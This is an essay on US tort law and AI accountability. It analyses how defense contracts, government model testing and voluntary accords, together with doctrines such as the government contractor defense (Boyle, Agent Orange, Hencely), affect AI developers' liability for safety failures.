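# How Government Partnerships Affect Accountability for AI Developers' Safety Failures

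## Whom an AI developer answers to, and how a government partner changes that

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train large general-purpose models and sell access to them. A developer is accountable when it must explain its conduct to someone who can impose consequences, whether a court, a regulator, a customer or the public. Governments have mostly been the ones demanding the explanation, but they now also buy models for their armed forces, test models before release and sponsor schemes under which outsiders audit the companies. A developer can cite any of these ties in its defense when a model causes harm. Some of them may also give it a liability shield, a rule or contract term that removes, caps or shifts the damages it would otherwise owe. How much protection the developer gets depends on who is holding it accountable and what that person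 has to prove.

### Four channels of accountability

The broadest channel is the tort claim, a civil suit over harm caused by carelessness or a defective product, usually under the law of a US state. Anyone injured can sue, including a bystander who has never used the model. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it.

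Suing an AI developer is easier than winning. Most claims will rest on negligence, which Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, considers the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. The plaintiff must show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused her injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. A claim can fail on any of these points. Negligence law broadly covers bodily injury and property damage, but it covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer has no one to hold liable under existing doctrine. Causation can be even harder to prove. If a criminal uses a model to help steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that a model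 was involved. Duty and foreseeability are already in dispute. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

Plaintiffs would often prefer to rely on products liability, which makes a commercial seller liable for injuries from a defective product without proof of carelessness (Institute for Law & AI, *Insuring emerging risks*, 2024). Whether a model counts as a product is an open question, and Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly settled whether even ordinary software does. The advantage is also limited, because a plaintiff who challenges a product's design must show that a reasonable alternative design existed, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026)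 points out, and showing this is much like proving fault.

Courts have had few chances to decide these questions, partly because most viable tort claims settle before judgment. In 2025, a federal trial judge refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle it, along with four related suits. Tech Justice Law (2026), which acts for the plaintiffs, announced three new suits against OpenAI in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

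An agency that shows a company broke a rule can fine it whether or not anyone got hurt, but the fine does not compensate anyone who did. The United States has had few rules to enforce. Ramakrishnan calls the regulation of model development and release "anemic", although California and New York have passed laws that require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers. Regulation and tort law also affect each other. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts treat a broken safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, but usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, unless a legislature has decided otherwise. That exception matters a good deal for government partners, because a legislature can make compliance a defense against liability.

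A customer has a narrower route, because it needs a contract and has to show that the developer broke a promise in it. The terms on warranties and damages caps therefore determine much of the outcome before anything goes wrong. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* describes products liability as a mixture of tort and contract law, so the two areas overlap, but a bystander has no contract to enforce. Unlike a bystander, a large customer also has the power to stop paying the developer.

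Reporters, outside researchers and legislators don't have to meet a burden of proof, and they can't award damages. But they can drive away a company's customers, bring its executives before a committee, or help pass a new statute. They need information to do this, and normally only legislators can compel anyone to provide it. Secrecy therefore hinders public scrutiny more than it hinders a lawsuit, where a plaintiff can at least ask a judge to order disclosure.

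### Three kinds of government tie

Under a defense contract, the government is the customer. It pays for the model and may write the specification, and its officers decide where to use the model. If the model fails, the developer will cite those decisions.

Under a testing agreement, a developer voluntarily gives a government body access to a model for evaluation. That body is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, in the United States. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 and seems to have been renamed again, since a November story, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), refers to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to the same story, the center's staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about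 their independence. In August, weeks after rogue agents breached companies, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The document was still not public in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Certification is a formal finding, by a government or a body it has approved, that a product or company meets a standard. The main recent American scheme, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is looser and consists of voluntary commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, with dates in January for control standards and board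 reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). An auditor hired by the company gives an opinion, which has no legal force of its own, though a jury might well hear about it.

### The government's immunity, and how it can reach a company

Sovereign immunity is the rule that people can sue a government only where it has consented. Until 1946, a person injured by a federal employee could in practice seek compensation only by asking Congress to pass a private bill (Contino and Kuersten, *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*, 2023). In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, Congress gave general consent to tort suits. The Supreme Court let a family proceed under the Act with a claim over an FBI raid on the wrong house, as the Congressional Research Service describes in *Martin v. United States* (2025).

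Congress kept the government immune from more than a dozen kinds of claim. The most important exception, for discretionary functions, covers claims over policy judgments. A judge asks whether the employee had a choice, and then whether policy considerations could influence that kind of choice. In *Rich v. United States* (2015), for example, an inmate stabbed by gang members lost his case because federal law let prison officials decide which inmates to house separately. The exception applies even if the official was negligent or nobody actually considered policy. It does not apply where a rule leaves the employee no choice. In *Berkovitz* (1988), a plaintiff who had allegedly caught polio from a vaccine could sue because he alleged that officials had licensed it without first obtaining test data that federal law required. The exception also doesn't cover simple laziness; the courts' example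 is an inspector who takes a smoke break instead of inspecting a machine.

This mostly favors the government in AI testing. Under a voluntary framework, the testers are likely to choose what to test and how rigorously, and a court would probably treat those as policy choices. A victim who complained that officials had wrongly called a model safe would face a separate exception for misrepresentation. An evaluator who skipped a mandatory test might still expose the government to a claim, but a voluntary scheme probably has few mandatory tests.

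The combatant-activities exception preserves the government's immunity for claims "arising out of the combatant activities of the military or naval forces", but only in time of war, according to the official text on GovInfo. In *Clark v. United States* (1996), it barred a claim by an army sergeant who blamed a child's birth defects on toxins and injections from the Gulf War.

The developer has none of this immunity, because a company that sells to the government is a contractor, not a federal employee. A victim who cannot recover from the government has more reason to sue the company. Any protection the company gets comes through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Because tort claims rest mostly on state law, one federal rule can remove them in all fifty states. Judges have inferred such rules from the government's own immunity, most famously for military suppliers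 in *Boyle* (1988), and the Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Hencely* (2026). *Badilla* (2021) arose after a civilian plane hit a mountain near Kabul. A federal appeals court held that the combatant-activities exception would preempt state claims against the air traffic control contractor only if the claims arose from its part in combat activities and the military had specifically authorized or directed the act. The military had not authorized the controller's decision to cancel the flight's landing clearance, so the exception did not block the suit.

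### The problem of many hands

A developer can also escape consequences even when no legal rule protects it, because of what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Each person's part may be too small, or too easy to excuse, to justify a sanction proportionate to the harm.

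Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, applies the idea to oil spills, bank failures and terrorist attacks. A typical excuse in such cases is that someone else would have done the same. Thompson replies that if the excuse works for one person, it works for everyone involved, and then no one is responsible. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 declined to blame any individuals, and one of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart.

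Thompson still thinks an executive can be at fault for a blunder without having foreseen it, provided the executive foresaw that blunders of that kind were probable. But even after everyone has been given their share of the blame, the harm may exceed the sum of what the individuals did. Thompson therefore wants named overseers to be responsible for fixing an organization's structure. They must be both independent and well informed, and Thompson concedes that these requirements conflict, because inside knowledge tends to come from friendly insiders.

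These arguments concern people within organizations. In an AI accident, many of the parties involved are organizations, such as the developer, a firm that adapted the model, the business that ran it, and perhaps an agency that tested it. The analogy between people and organizations is imperfect because organizations can pay damages and a court can divide those damages among them, though the division is hard. *Acting with AI* (2026) treats allocating fault among several parties as a harder problem than establishing that some duty of care exists. It warns that without a method for allocating fault, either victims will go uncompensated or developers will face wildly unpredictable liability.

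### One accident, three effects

Government involvement can protect a developer in three different ways. The law may bar a legal claim against it, the evidence may be inaccessible, or the parties may divide the blame so that none of them bears much of it.

Suppose a developer submits a model to a government body for testing before release. The testers find that the model sometimes dismisses a real alarm when many sound together, and they report this confidentially. The developer makes a partial fix and releases the model. A software firm adapts it to supervise industrial plants, and a chemical company installs it. Eight months later, the model dismisses a pressure alarm, the night crew trusts it, and a chlorine leak kills sixty people in the next town.

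A legal bar defeats a claim regardless of its merits, so the families could recover nothing even if they had an email in which the developer admitted everything. If they sue the government over the quality of its testing, they will probably lose at the threshold under the discretionary-function exception, however poor the testing was. Passing a voluntary test does not by itself bar their claim against the developer. The developer would need something more, such as a statute that made a passed test a defense, or an army contract under which the model followed the army's own specification.

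Now suppose there is no bar, but the report stays confidential. The families have to show that the developer knew, or should have known, about the fault. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that a company's internal safety reports are admissible to prove this, and a copy of the testers' findings in the developer's files might nearly decide the case. Without it, the claim would depend on competing expert testimony about what a careful developer would have discovered. Ramakrishnan expects that plaintiffs will usually be able to find enough evidence where a model has behaved egregiously, but that the added cost and uncertainty will lower their settlements and deter some from suing. Lawyers will probably think the search worthwhile when sixty people have died, but they may not for a single modest injury, and a reporter who wants the same document cannot ask a judge to order its release. In both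 cases, the testing agreement's confidentiality terms matter a great deal.

Finally, suppose the report comes out and the jury hears everything. Each defendant now has someone else to blame. Suppose also that state law lets jurors assign a share of fault to an immune party. The damages are $600 million, and the jury assigns 40 percent of the fault to the chemical company, 30 percent to the developer, 10 percent to the software firm and 20 percent to the government testers. If each defendant pays only its own share, the developer owes $180 million and the government's $120 million goes unpaid. If the jury would otherwise have assigned the government's 20 percent to the developer, the test has saved the developer $120 million, even though it gave the developer no immunity.

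Under joint and several liability, however, the families could collect the full $600 million from the developer, for instance if the chemical company went bankrupt. Some versions of that rule apply only to a defendant whose share of fault passes a threshold, such as 51 percent, so a few percentage points can change what a defendant may have to pay by hundreds of millions of dollars. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) uses four scenarios of harm from generative AI to test whether mock jurors adjust their percentages to trigger or avoid such thresholds. It cites earlier work by Best and Donohue, who found that real juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above half in places where doing so would bar the victim from recovering anything. The comparison is only suggestive because states differ in other ways, but it is a reason not to treat a jury's percentages as a neutral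 measurement. Colorado's 2026 law replacing its AI Act addresses the allocation of fault directly.

Outside court, nobody divides fault by percentage. If a legislative committee investigated the leak, the developer would say that the government had tested the model, and the agency would say that testing it did not mean approving it. A committee reluctant to single anyone out could then decline to assign blame, as the September 11 commission did.

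## The government contractor defense and how it applies to AI models

A US government contractor can sometimes defeat a tort claim by showing that it did what the government told it to do. Judges developed this defense largely without a statute, and they have tied it to the specific decision the government made. An AI developer may find the defense hard to use, because an agency can buy a model without deciding much about how the model behaves.

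### Dikes and defoliants

In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), the government had hired a company to build dikes in the Missouri River to make it easier to navigate. As expected, the redirected river washed away almost 100 acres of the Yearsley family's land. The Supreme Court held that the company did not have to pay for the lost land, because the government had validly authorized the work and the company had stayed within its instructions. The Court explained this year in *GEO Group v. Menocal* that a contractor loses this protection if it exceeds its authority or if that authority was invalid.

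The makers of Agent Orange wanted similar protection for selling a product. Between 1961 and 1971, US forces sprayed Agent Orange and related herbicides in Vietnam to clear forest cover and destroy crops. Agent Orange was a mixture of two weedkillers, and making one of them, 2,4,5-T, left traces of dioxin, a toxic byproduct. Veterans who blamed dioxin for their cancers and other illnesses began a class action in the late 1970s. The companies settled for $180 million in 1984, on the eve of trial. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviewed this history in *In re "Agent Orange" Product Liability Litigation* (2008), had earlier called that sum "nuisance value" because the veterans faced such formidable obstacles. With interest, the fund grew to about $330 million. Some 291,000 class members filed claims, so they received on average at most about $1,130 each.

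The plaintiffs in 287 cases opted out of the Agent Orange settlement and received nothing. The trial judge ruled that none of them could prove that Agent Orange had caused a particular illness, or which company had made the batch in question, and that a military contractor defense barred their claims in any case. The Second Circuit gave a policy reason for the defense in *In re "Agent Orange" Product Liability Litigation* (1987), writing that civilian judges and juries are not competent to weigh injuries against the military efficiency that would be lost in avoiding them.

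### The helicopter hatch

The Supreme Court adopted a version of the defense a year later, in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine pilot, drowned when his helicopter crashed off the Virginia coast during a training exercise. Three crewmen got out through open windows in the back, but the window beside Boyle opened only outward, against the pressure of the sea, according to *Liability Issue* in the Los Angeles Times. Boyle's father sued the manufacturer under state law, arguing that this escape hatch should have opened inward, although the government's contract required it to open outward.

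No statute gave the manufacturer a defense, so the Court constructed one. It first found that the federal government has a special interest in the liability of companies that carry out its procurement contracts. That interest alone could not displace state law, which gives way only where it significantly conflicts with a federal policy. The Court found such a policy in the discretionary-function exception, which keeps the government immune from suit over its policy judgments. Choosing a design for military equipment is such a judgment because it can mean trading safety for combat effectiveness. If juries could hold suppliers liable for following the government's choice, they would be second-guessing the officials who made it, and suppliers would pass the cost on to the government through higher prices. The Court also saw little sense in protecting the government's judgment when it builds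 a helicopter itself but not when it orders one from a company.

The Court limited the defense to suppliers who can satisfy three conditions:

1. **Specification:** the United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. **Conformity:** the equipment conformed to them.
3. **Disclosure:** the supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

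The specification and conformity conditions ensure that a government official, and not only the supplier, considered the disputed feature. Without the disclosure condition, a supplier would have an incentive to hide a risk, because it could keep the contract and still escape liability for the harm.

The Court rejected a broader rule that would have barred every suit by military personnel against a supplier. That rule would have protected companies even for features the government never asked for. The defense therefore depends much more on what the government decided than on whether the victim served in the military. The Fifth Circuit, for instance, has applied it against civilians who said Agent Orange injured them.

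### How much approval is enough

The Second Circuit's 2008 Agent Orange decision is relevant to AI because the government's specifications never mentioned dioxin. Sixteen veterans and families had sued over illnesses that appeared after 1994, when the settlement fund stopped taking claims. They argued that the Army had bought an ordinary commercial product, rubber-stamped the companies' own formula, and made no decision about dioxin.

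The court agreed that a company gets no protection for selling the government an off-the-shelf product. But Agent Orange was not off-the-shelf, because it contained 2,4,5-T at a purity above 90 percent, compared with at most 55 percent in the commercial versions. Suggesting some of the specifications did not disqualify the companies either, because officials only have to approve a specification after reviewing it independently and meaningfully. At a 1968 meeting, for example, officials had insisted on a chemical test despite the industry's resistance.

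The judges found the argument about dioxin harder. The veterans pointed to a German manufacturer's process that ran at a lower temperature and, they said, left little or no dioxin. The companies admitted that their contracts did not require any particular process. Dow had adopted the German method, or something like it, while the Army was ordering more and more herbicide. A jury could therefore have found that the companies could satisfy both the Army and state law.

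The companies still won, because the Army had investigated the toxicity and kept buying. In April 1963, officials and company representatives met at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland to review the data on Agent Purple, a related mixture that the veterans considered the most toxic. They concluded that it posed no health hazard in the way the military was using it. The court relied on an earlier case about a cable connecting a parachute to the crew module of a fighter jet. The Air Force had found that the cable's coating cut easily and let the steel corrode, changed its maintenance manual, and ordered more of the same cable. In the Second Circuit's view, an official who reorders a product knowing about its defect has approved that defect, just as if the contract had specified it.

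The court set a fairly forgiving standard for disclosure. A supplier must tell the government about known dangers that are "substantial enough to influence the military decision", but need not repeat what the government already knows. Internal records showed that the companies worried about chloracne, a severe skin disease, and liver damage among their factory workers. It was unclear how much of this they had told the government. But the judges found no evidence that the companies had known of a cancer risk, or of any serious danger to troops in the field that would have changed the Army's decision.

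The Ninth Circuit also accepted fairly general government approval in *Determan v. The Boeing Company* (FindLaw), a 2019 decision about the crash of an Osprey aircraft. A dead serviceman's parents blamed the filter that keeps particles out of the engine and said the government had never considered how reactive sand would affect it. The court replied that the government had approved detailed specifications and a final drawing that covered the filter, and that a supplier does not need consent for every possible defect. The court implied that approving only a performance standard would not have been enough.

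### The Bagram bombing

On Veterans Day 2016, a Taliban operative named Ahmad Nayeb, wearing a bomb under his clothes, was walking toward a five-kilometer race at Bagram Airfield, then the largest US base in Afghanistan. When Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, tried to question him, Nayeb detonated the bomb. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17, including Hencely, whose fractured skull and brain injuries left him permanently disabled. The Army concluded that Hencely had probably prevented a much worse attack.

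Nayeb worked at the base's vehicle yard for a subcontractor of Fluor, a large military contractor. The military's Afghan First policy required its contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible. Military screeners knew of Nayeb's past involvement with the Taliban but cleared him anyway. Fluor was then responsible for supervising him, and base rules required the company to escort him everywhere except at his work site and to keep him in constant view.

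The Army's investigators found Fluor primarily responsible. Its supervisors did not clearly understand who was supposed to be watching Nayeb. They failed to discipline him adequately for sleeping on the job and leaving his work area, either of which was grounds for firing him. They let him check out tools he did not need for his job, and he used them to build the bomb on the base. At the end of his shift, they relied on a sign-out system run by another Afghan employee when they should have escorted him to the exit. On the day of the attack, he went undetected for nearly an hour.

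Hencely sued Fluor under South Carolina law for negligent supervision, among other things. The lower courts threw out the case under a doctrine called battlefield preemption. The Fourth Circuit reasoned that the government's immunity for combatant activities is meant to keep state tort law off the battlefield altogether. A contractor working under military command in wartime would therefore be safe from suit even if it had disobeyed the military.

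The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule 6–3 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* on April 22, 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that no statute or constitutional provision barred the suit, and that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it "to do the very thing" the plaintiff complains of. Fluor's alleged failures went against the government's instructions, so a state-law duty to supervise Nayeb properly could hardly conflict with a federal policy that required the same thing.

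Thomas drew on a contrast in *Boyle* between a helicopter and an air conditioner. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only how much cooling it must provide, the manufacturer can add a safety feature required by state law and still fill the order, so it has no excuse for leaving the feature out. The helicopter manufacturer in *Boyle* could not follow both the government's design and state law, because the hatch could not open both inward and outward. Fluor's case resembled the air conditioner because the Army had told Fluor to hire Afghans and run logistics but had not told it to leave Nayeb unsupervised.

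Thomas also stressed that *Boyle* does not bar many suits. Preemption would generally not apply if the government bought a stock model, or if its specifications were "silent as to the complained-of defect". Both remarks restate *Boyle*, and Fluor's case concerned services, so neither was necessary to the outcome. Lower courts are still likely to take the remarks seriously, and many agencies would buy a commercial AI model under these conditions.

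Fluor and the federal government also argued that the Constitution bars state tort suits over a contractor's work in a combat zone because it gives war powers to Congress and the president. Thomas answered with cases going back to 1804, when the Court held a Navy captain liable for seizing a Danish ship on orders that exceeded what Congress had authorized. Congress can choose to protect contractors, as it did for those who carry out atomic weapons tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor...* (2026) notes that the decision also displaced similar rules in the D.C. and Third Circuits, and that Congress could overrule it by statute.

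The Court decided only that the suit could go ahead, and Hencely still had to prove negligence. Defense lawyers disagree about how much the decision changed. A Bracewell lawyer told Bloomberg Law that it "does not change anything", since contractors can still claim protection in certain cases (Bracewell, 2026). That may be right for a supplier who follows a detailed design, but it seems to understate the change for contractors in a war zone, who could previously win in some courts without showing that anyone had authorized what they did.

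### The dissent's worry about blaming the military

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh. Alito accepted that Fluor might well be partly responsible, but doubted that a court could judge Fluor without also judging the military. Officers had weighed the danger of bringing former Taliban members onto the base against the benefits of winning over Afghans and building their economy, and had accepted the risk. Alito thought state juries should not review that decision.

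Fluor had said it would do what Alito feared and use an "empty chair" defense, blaming the military, which was not a party to the case. To support that defense, it could demand sensitive documents about threats to the base and question commanders under oath about why they had cleared Nayeb. The government might then have to invoke the state-secrets privilege, which it treats as a last resort. Alito added that contractors who fear a lawsuit might weigh their commanders' orders against what a jury could say years later. A court might even have to apply Afghan law as it stood in 2016, because the injury happened in Afghanistan.

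The majority had a partial answer, since the Fourth Circuit had itself concluded that the claims could be resolved without judging whether the military acted reasonably. The question was whether Fluor had followed the rules it was given. But a plaintiff cannot stop a defendant from blaming the military, and an AI developer could argue that officers had chosen the wrong model for the task, ignored its test results or failed to train the people using it. Proving any of this might require classified evaluations and records of what users typed. Alito's warning is therefore realistic about how such a trial might go, whether or not it justifies barring the suit.

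### What counts as a precise specification for a trained model

None of these rulings concerned an AI model, so applying them to one requires some guesswork. A student article written before *Hencely*, Skubisz-Gonzalez's *Has the law of products liability kept up with current military contractor practice?*, considers a related problem with an Army headset that overlays digital information on a soldier's view. Microsoft won the original contract in 2018, and Anduril, a defense technology company, took it over in April 2025. In 2022, the Pentagon's inspector general warned that the program, worth up to $21.88 billion, had no adequate measure of whether soldiers would accept the headset. Skubisz-Gonzalez asks whether anyone could have written reasonably precise specifications for technology at such an early stage, and suggests that the defense might not apply. The missing measure is weak evidence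 for this, because the Army could lack a standard for soldiers' satisfaction and still have approved detailed designs for the part that hurt someone. Whether reasonably precise specifications are possible for such new technology is still a good question, and it is harder to answer for AI.

A drawing showed where the hinge went on the escape hatch in *Boyle*, but a trained model has nothing quite like that drawing. Engineers choose the data, the size of the model and how they reward its answers, and training then sets billions of numbers that produce its behavior. No official could tell from reviewing those numbers how the model would behave. An agency can still write requirements, and how much they protect the developer would depend on what they cover.

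A performance target, such as answering 95 percent of supply questions correctly, would help the developer's defense least because, like the air conditioner's cooling capacity, it leaves the developer free to choose how to meet it. A requirement for a particular behavior would help much more. If the contract requires the model to answer questions about explosives without refusing, an official has plainly made that choice, and a claim that the model should have refused would contradict it.

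An agency might also test a finished version of the model and approve it as a whole. In one case that the Second Circuit cites, a court found the specification condition satisfied after the government had reviewed a contractor's detailed drawings several times and evaluated test models. An AI developer could argue that a serious evaluation of its system also satisfies this condition. The outcome would then depend largely on how broadly the judge described the defect. In the Agent Orange case, the judges said that the allegedly defective product was the 2,4,5-T containing dioxin, and refused to treat the dioxin as a separate product that the Army had never specified. A developer would similarly argue that the agency had approved the model, including its harmful behavior, while a victim would argue that nobody at the agency had considered the behavior that caused the injury. After *Hencely*,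 the victim probably has the better argument, unless records show that officials examined the behavior and accepted it.

Training methods raise the same difficulty as the German process for making 2,4,5-T. If the developer could have used cleaner data or more safety training and still met every contract requirement, it could have obeyed both the contract and state law. It would then need to show that officials knew about the resulting flaw and bought the model anyway. It is unclear whether that is still enough. Thomas wrote that the defense generally fails when the specifications do not address the point in dispute, and the Agent Orange specifications did not mention dioxin. But an official who studies a flaw and reorders the product has made a decision, and a lawsuit over the flaw would ask a court to second-guess it.

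Conformity is also less straightforward for a model than for a hatch, because a model can give different answers to the same question. A contract that allows a stated error rate can therefore protect a developer more than one that forbids every error. Suppose a contract says that a model must never invent a part number. A single invented number would breach it, and the developer would lose the defense for any harm that followed. Now suppose the contract allows ten invented numbers in every 10,000 answers, and testing finds six. The developer could argue that the answer that led to an injury was one of the errors the government had agreed to accept.

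The developer would also have to prove that the government had approved the version in use. In the Osprey case, the court accepted the government's certification that the aircraft matched its specifications and disregarded tests of a different filter. If a developer updates its model every few weeks, its best evidence could concern a version that was not in use at the time of the accident.

### Applying the test to three models

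**A commercial model sold unchanged.** In a hypothetical case, an Army depot subscribes to the same model that businesses use. A mechanic asks how tightly to fasten the wheel nuts on a truck, and the model gives an invented figure. A wheel comes off on a public road and kills a cyclist, whose family sues the developer. The developer fails the specification condition because nobody in the Army decided what the model should do when it has no reliable figure. The defense requires all three conditions, so the developer would lose it even if the product matched its description and the developer had disclosed its faults. Running the model on a secure military network would not change this, because the security features are unrelated to invented figures.

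The developer's position might improve when the contract came up for renewal. Suppose the Army measured how often the model invented figures, told mechanics to check every answer against the manual, and renewed the contract with the model unchanged. The developer could then cite the parachute cable case. That argument would cover the flaw the Army had studied, in the copies or subscriptions it bought afterward, but it would not protect the developer from the original claim by the cyclist's family.

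**The government orders a model's safeguards loosened.** Suppose technicians in a bomb-disposal unit complain that a model refuses too many questions about explosives. The contracting officer orders the developer in writing to remove the refusals on a list of topics. The developer complies and reports that the altered model gets 4 percent of questions about older fuzes wrong, up from 1 percent. The Army reviews the figures and accepts delivery. A technician follows one of the wrong answers and dies.

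If the technician's family argues that the model should have refused to answer, the developer will probably win. State law would require a refusal that the Army had ordered the company to remove, much as Boyle's father wanted a hatch that the contract ruled out. The family would do better to argue that the developer retrained the model carelessly and could have removed the refusals without making the answers worse. The Army's order did not specify a training method. The developer would reply that the Army had seen the 4 percent figure and accepted it, and the outcome might depend on whether officials had really considered the number or just filed the report. A general notice that AI can make mistakes would have helped the developer far less than that specific figure.

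The written order also limits what the developer can safely do. If the developer had removed refusals on every topic because that was easier, and someone outside the unit had used the model to build a bomb, the developer could not say that the Army had ordered that change, and its position would be close to Fluor's.

**A custom system with a hidden flaw.** Finally, imagine that the Navy commissions a model to identify helicopters that need repair. Officials approve the sensor data, the list of faults to detect and the alarm thresholds, and the finished system matches what they approved. Shortly before delivery, two engineers at the company find that the system misses cracks in a gearbox when the sensors run hot. They record the problem, but their manager, worried that payment will be late, does not tell the Navy. A gearbox later fails, and the crew dies.

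Here the developer could satisfy the specification and conformity conditions and still lose on disclosure. The families would argue that the Navy would have delayed the system or ordered more inspections if it had known. The developer might reply that Navy testers had already found the flaw, or that the engineers' result was too preliminary to count as knowledge of a danger. It might also argue that the flaw was too minor to affect the Navy's decision, as the Agent Orange makers successfully argued about their workers' skin disease, but that would be hard to maintain about a gearbox. The dates on the engineers' notes and the Navy's test reports would matter greatly.

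The disclosure condition covers only what the supplier knew. If the engineers had never tested the system with hot sensors, the developer would have had nothing to disclose and might have kept the defense. Losing the defense does not make the developer liable, because the families would still have to prove their case under state law. The engineers' notes would help them do that.

### Warnings to users and sales to civilian agencies

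A developer that has told the government everything may still face a claim that it failed to warn the people who used the model. In the Agent Orange litigation, the trial judge held that the defense barred both the veterans' design claims and their failure-to-warn claims, and the veterans appealed only on design. The reasoning in *Boyle* suggests some caution about extending that result, because an official who approves a design has not necessarily decided what the user manual should say. The Second Circuit, quoting its earlier decision in an asbestos case, says a supplier must be able to say "The Government made me do it". A developer could say this if the Army had ordered it to remove an on-screen warning that distracted soldiers. It would struggle to say so if the subject of warnings had never come up, since it could have added one without breaking its contract.

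Courts disagree about whether the defense covers civilian purchases. The Third, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have applied *Boyle* to civilian contracts, while the Ninth Circuit has generally confined it to military equipment, according to Law360's *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation* (2026). The Supreme Court has not settled the question. The LSU Law Center's *The Government Contractor Defense* cites a 1996 decision in which the Court described the defense as protecting products made "for the Government", without mentioning the military. Alito's dissent in *Hencely* said the *Boyle* analysis would have been the same if a civilian agency had ordered the helicopter, but only three justices signed that opinion.

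The split could matter for AI developers because many have their headquarters in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. If a model built to a benefits agency's specifications harmed someone, its developer might have a defense in federal court in Philadelphia but not in San Francisco. Many civilian sales would fail the test anyway, since an agency that buys an AI office assistant is likely to take the stock version.

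### No immediate appeal

*GEO Group v. Menocal*, decided on February 25, 2026, suggests that if a judge rejects a developer's defense before trial, the developer will have to go through the trial before it can appeal. GEO ran an immigration detention center in Aurora, Colorado. Detainees sued over a policy that made them clean common areas without pay, under threat of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and another that paid them $1 a day for other work. GEO invoked *Yearsley*, saying the immigration agency had authorized both policies. The trial judge found that GEO had developed the work rules on its own, and the company appealed immediately.

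All nine justices agreed that GEO had to wait until after trial to appeal. Justice Elena Kagan distinguished an immunity, which spares a defendant from standing trial whether or not it broke the law, from a defense, which shows that the defendant is not liable. An appeal after trial does little to restore an immunity, so a defendant who is refused one can appeal immediately. An appeals court can still correct a wrongly refused defense after the verdict. *Yearsley* is a defense because it protects a contractor only for acting lawfully within valid instructions. Kagan also rejected GEO's claim to a borrowed form of sovereign immunity, because that immunity belongs to the government alone. FBT Gibbons' *A Shield, Not an Escape Hatch* notes that the government had sided with the detainees on this point.

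The ruling did not directly concern the *Boyle* defense, but Law360 expects the same result there. Whether a product matched its specifications is a question about the merits, and the Fourth Circuit, among other courts, had already refused immediate appeals in such cases. A trial judge can permit an early appeal on a difficult question of law, but judges rarely do. Contractors might also try to claim qualified immunity, which protects people who perform government functions and allows an immediate appeal. The Supreme Court has denied it to guards at for-profit prisons and granted it to a private lawyer doing government work, but has never decided whether corporate contractors can claim it.

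Mann, in *Court rejects ICE contractor's right to immediate appeal*, doubts the decision changes much about when people would have expected to be able to appeal. A developer with a strong record can still win without a trial, as the Osprey's manufacturers did. But if the trial judge thinks a jury should decide what the government approved, the developer will usually have to hand over its test results and internal messages and pay for a trial before an appeals court considers the defense, so it has a good reason to settle.

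## Statutes that limit liability for companies working with the government

Congress can protect a company even when no official specified its product, a situation in which a judge would usually reject the contractor defense. It has written special rules for sellers of antiterrorism technology, contractors doing unusually dangerous defense work, companies that obey emergency production orders, and nuclear plants. An immunity or a cap reduces what victims can collect from the company, while an indemnity leaves their claims intact but has the government pay. Dover and McGovern distinguish these protections in *Risk Mitigation Approaches for Government Contractors*. The difference matters to victims, who may be better off suing an indemnified company than an uninsured one.

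### The SAFETY Act

The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets the Secretary of Homeland Security limit the liability of companies that sell antiterrorism technology. The statute (*Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies*, 2023) covers products and services, including information technology, that were "designed, developed, modified, or procured for the specific purpose" of preventing or detecting terrorism or limiting the harm it does. When a seller applies, the Secretary considers whether the technology works, how large the seller's potential liability is, and whether the seller would probably keep the technology off the market without protection.

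The basic approval, called designation, caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance the Secretary requires it to carry. The Secretary cannot require more insurance than the seller can reasonably buy on the world market without unreasonably distorting the product's price. If the required amount is $300 million and an attack causes $2 billion of damage for which the seller would otherwise be liable, the victims could collect at most 15% of that amount from the seller.

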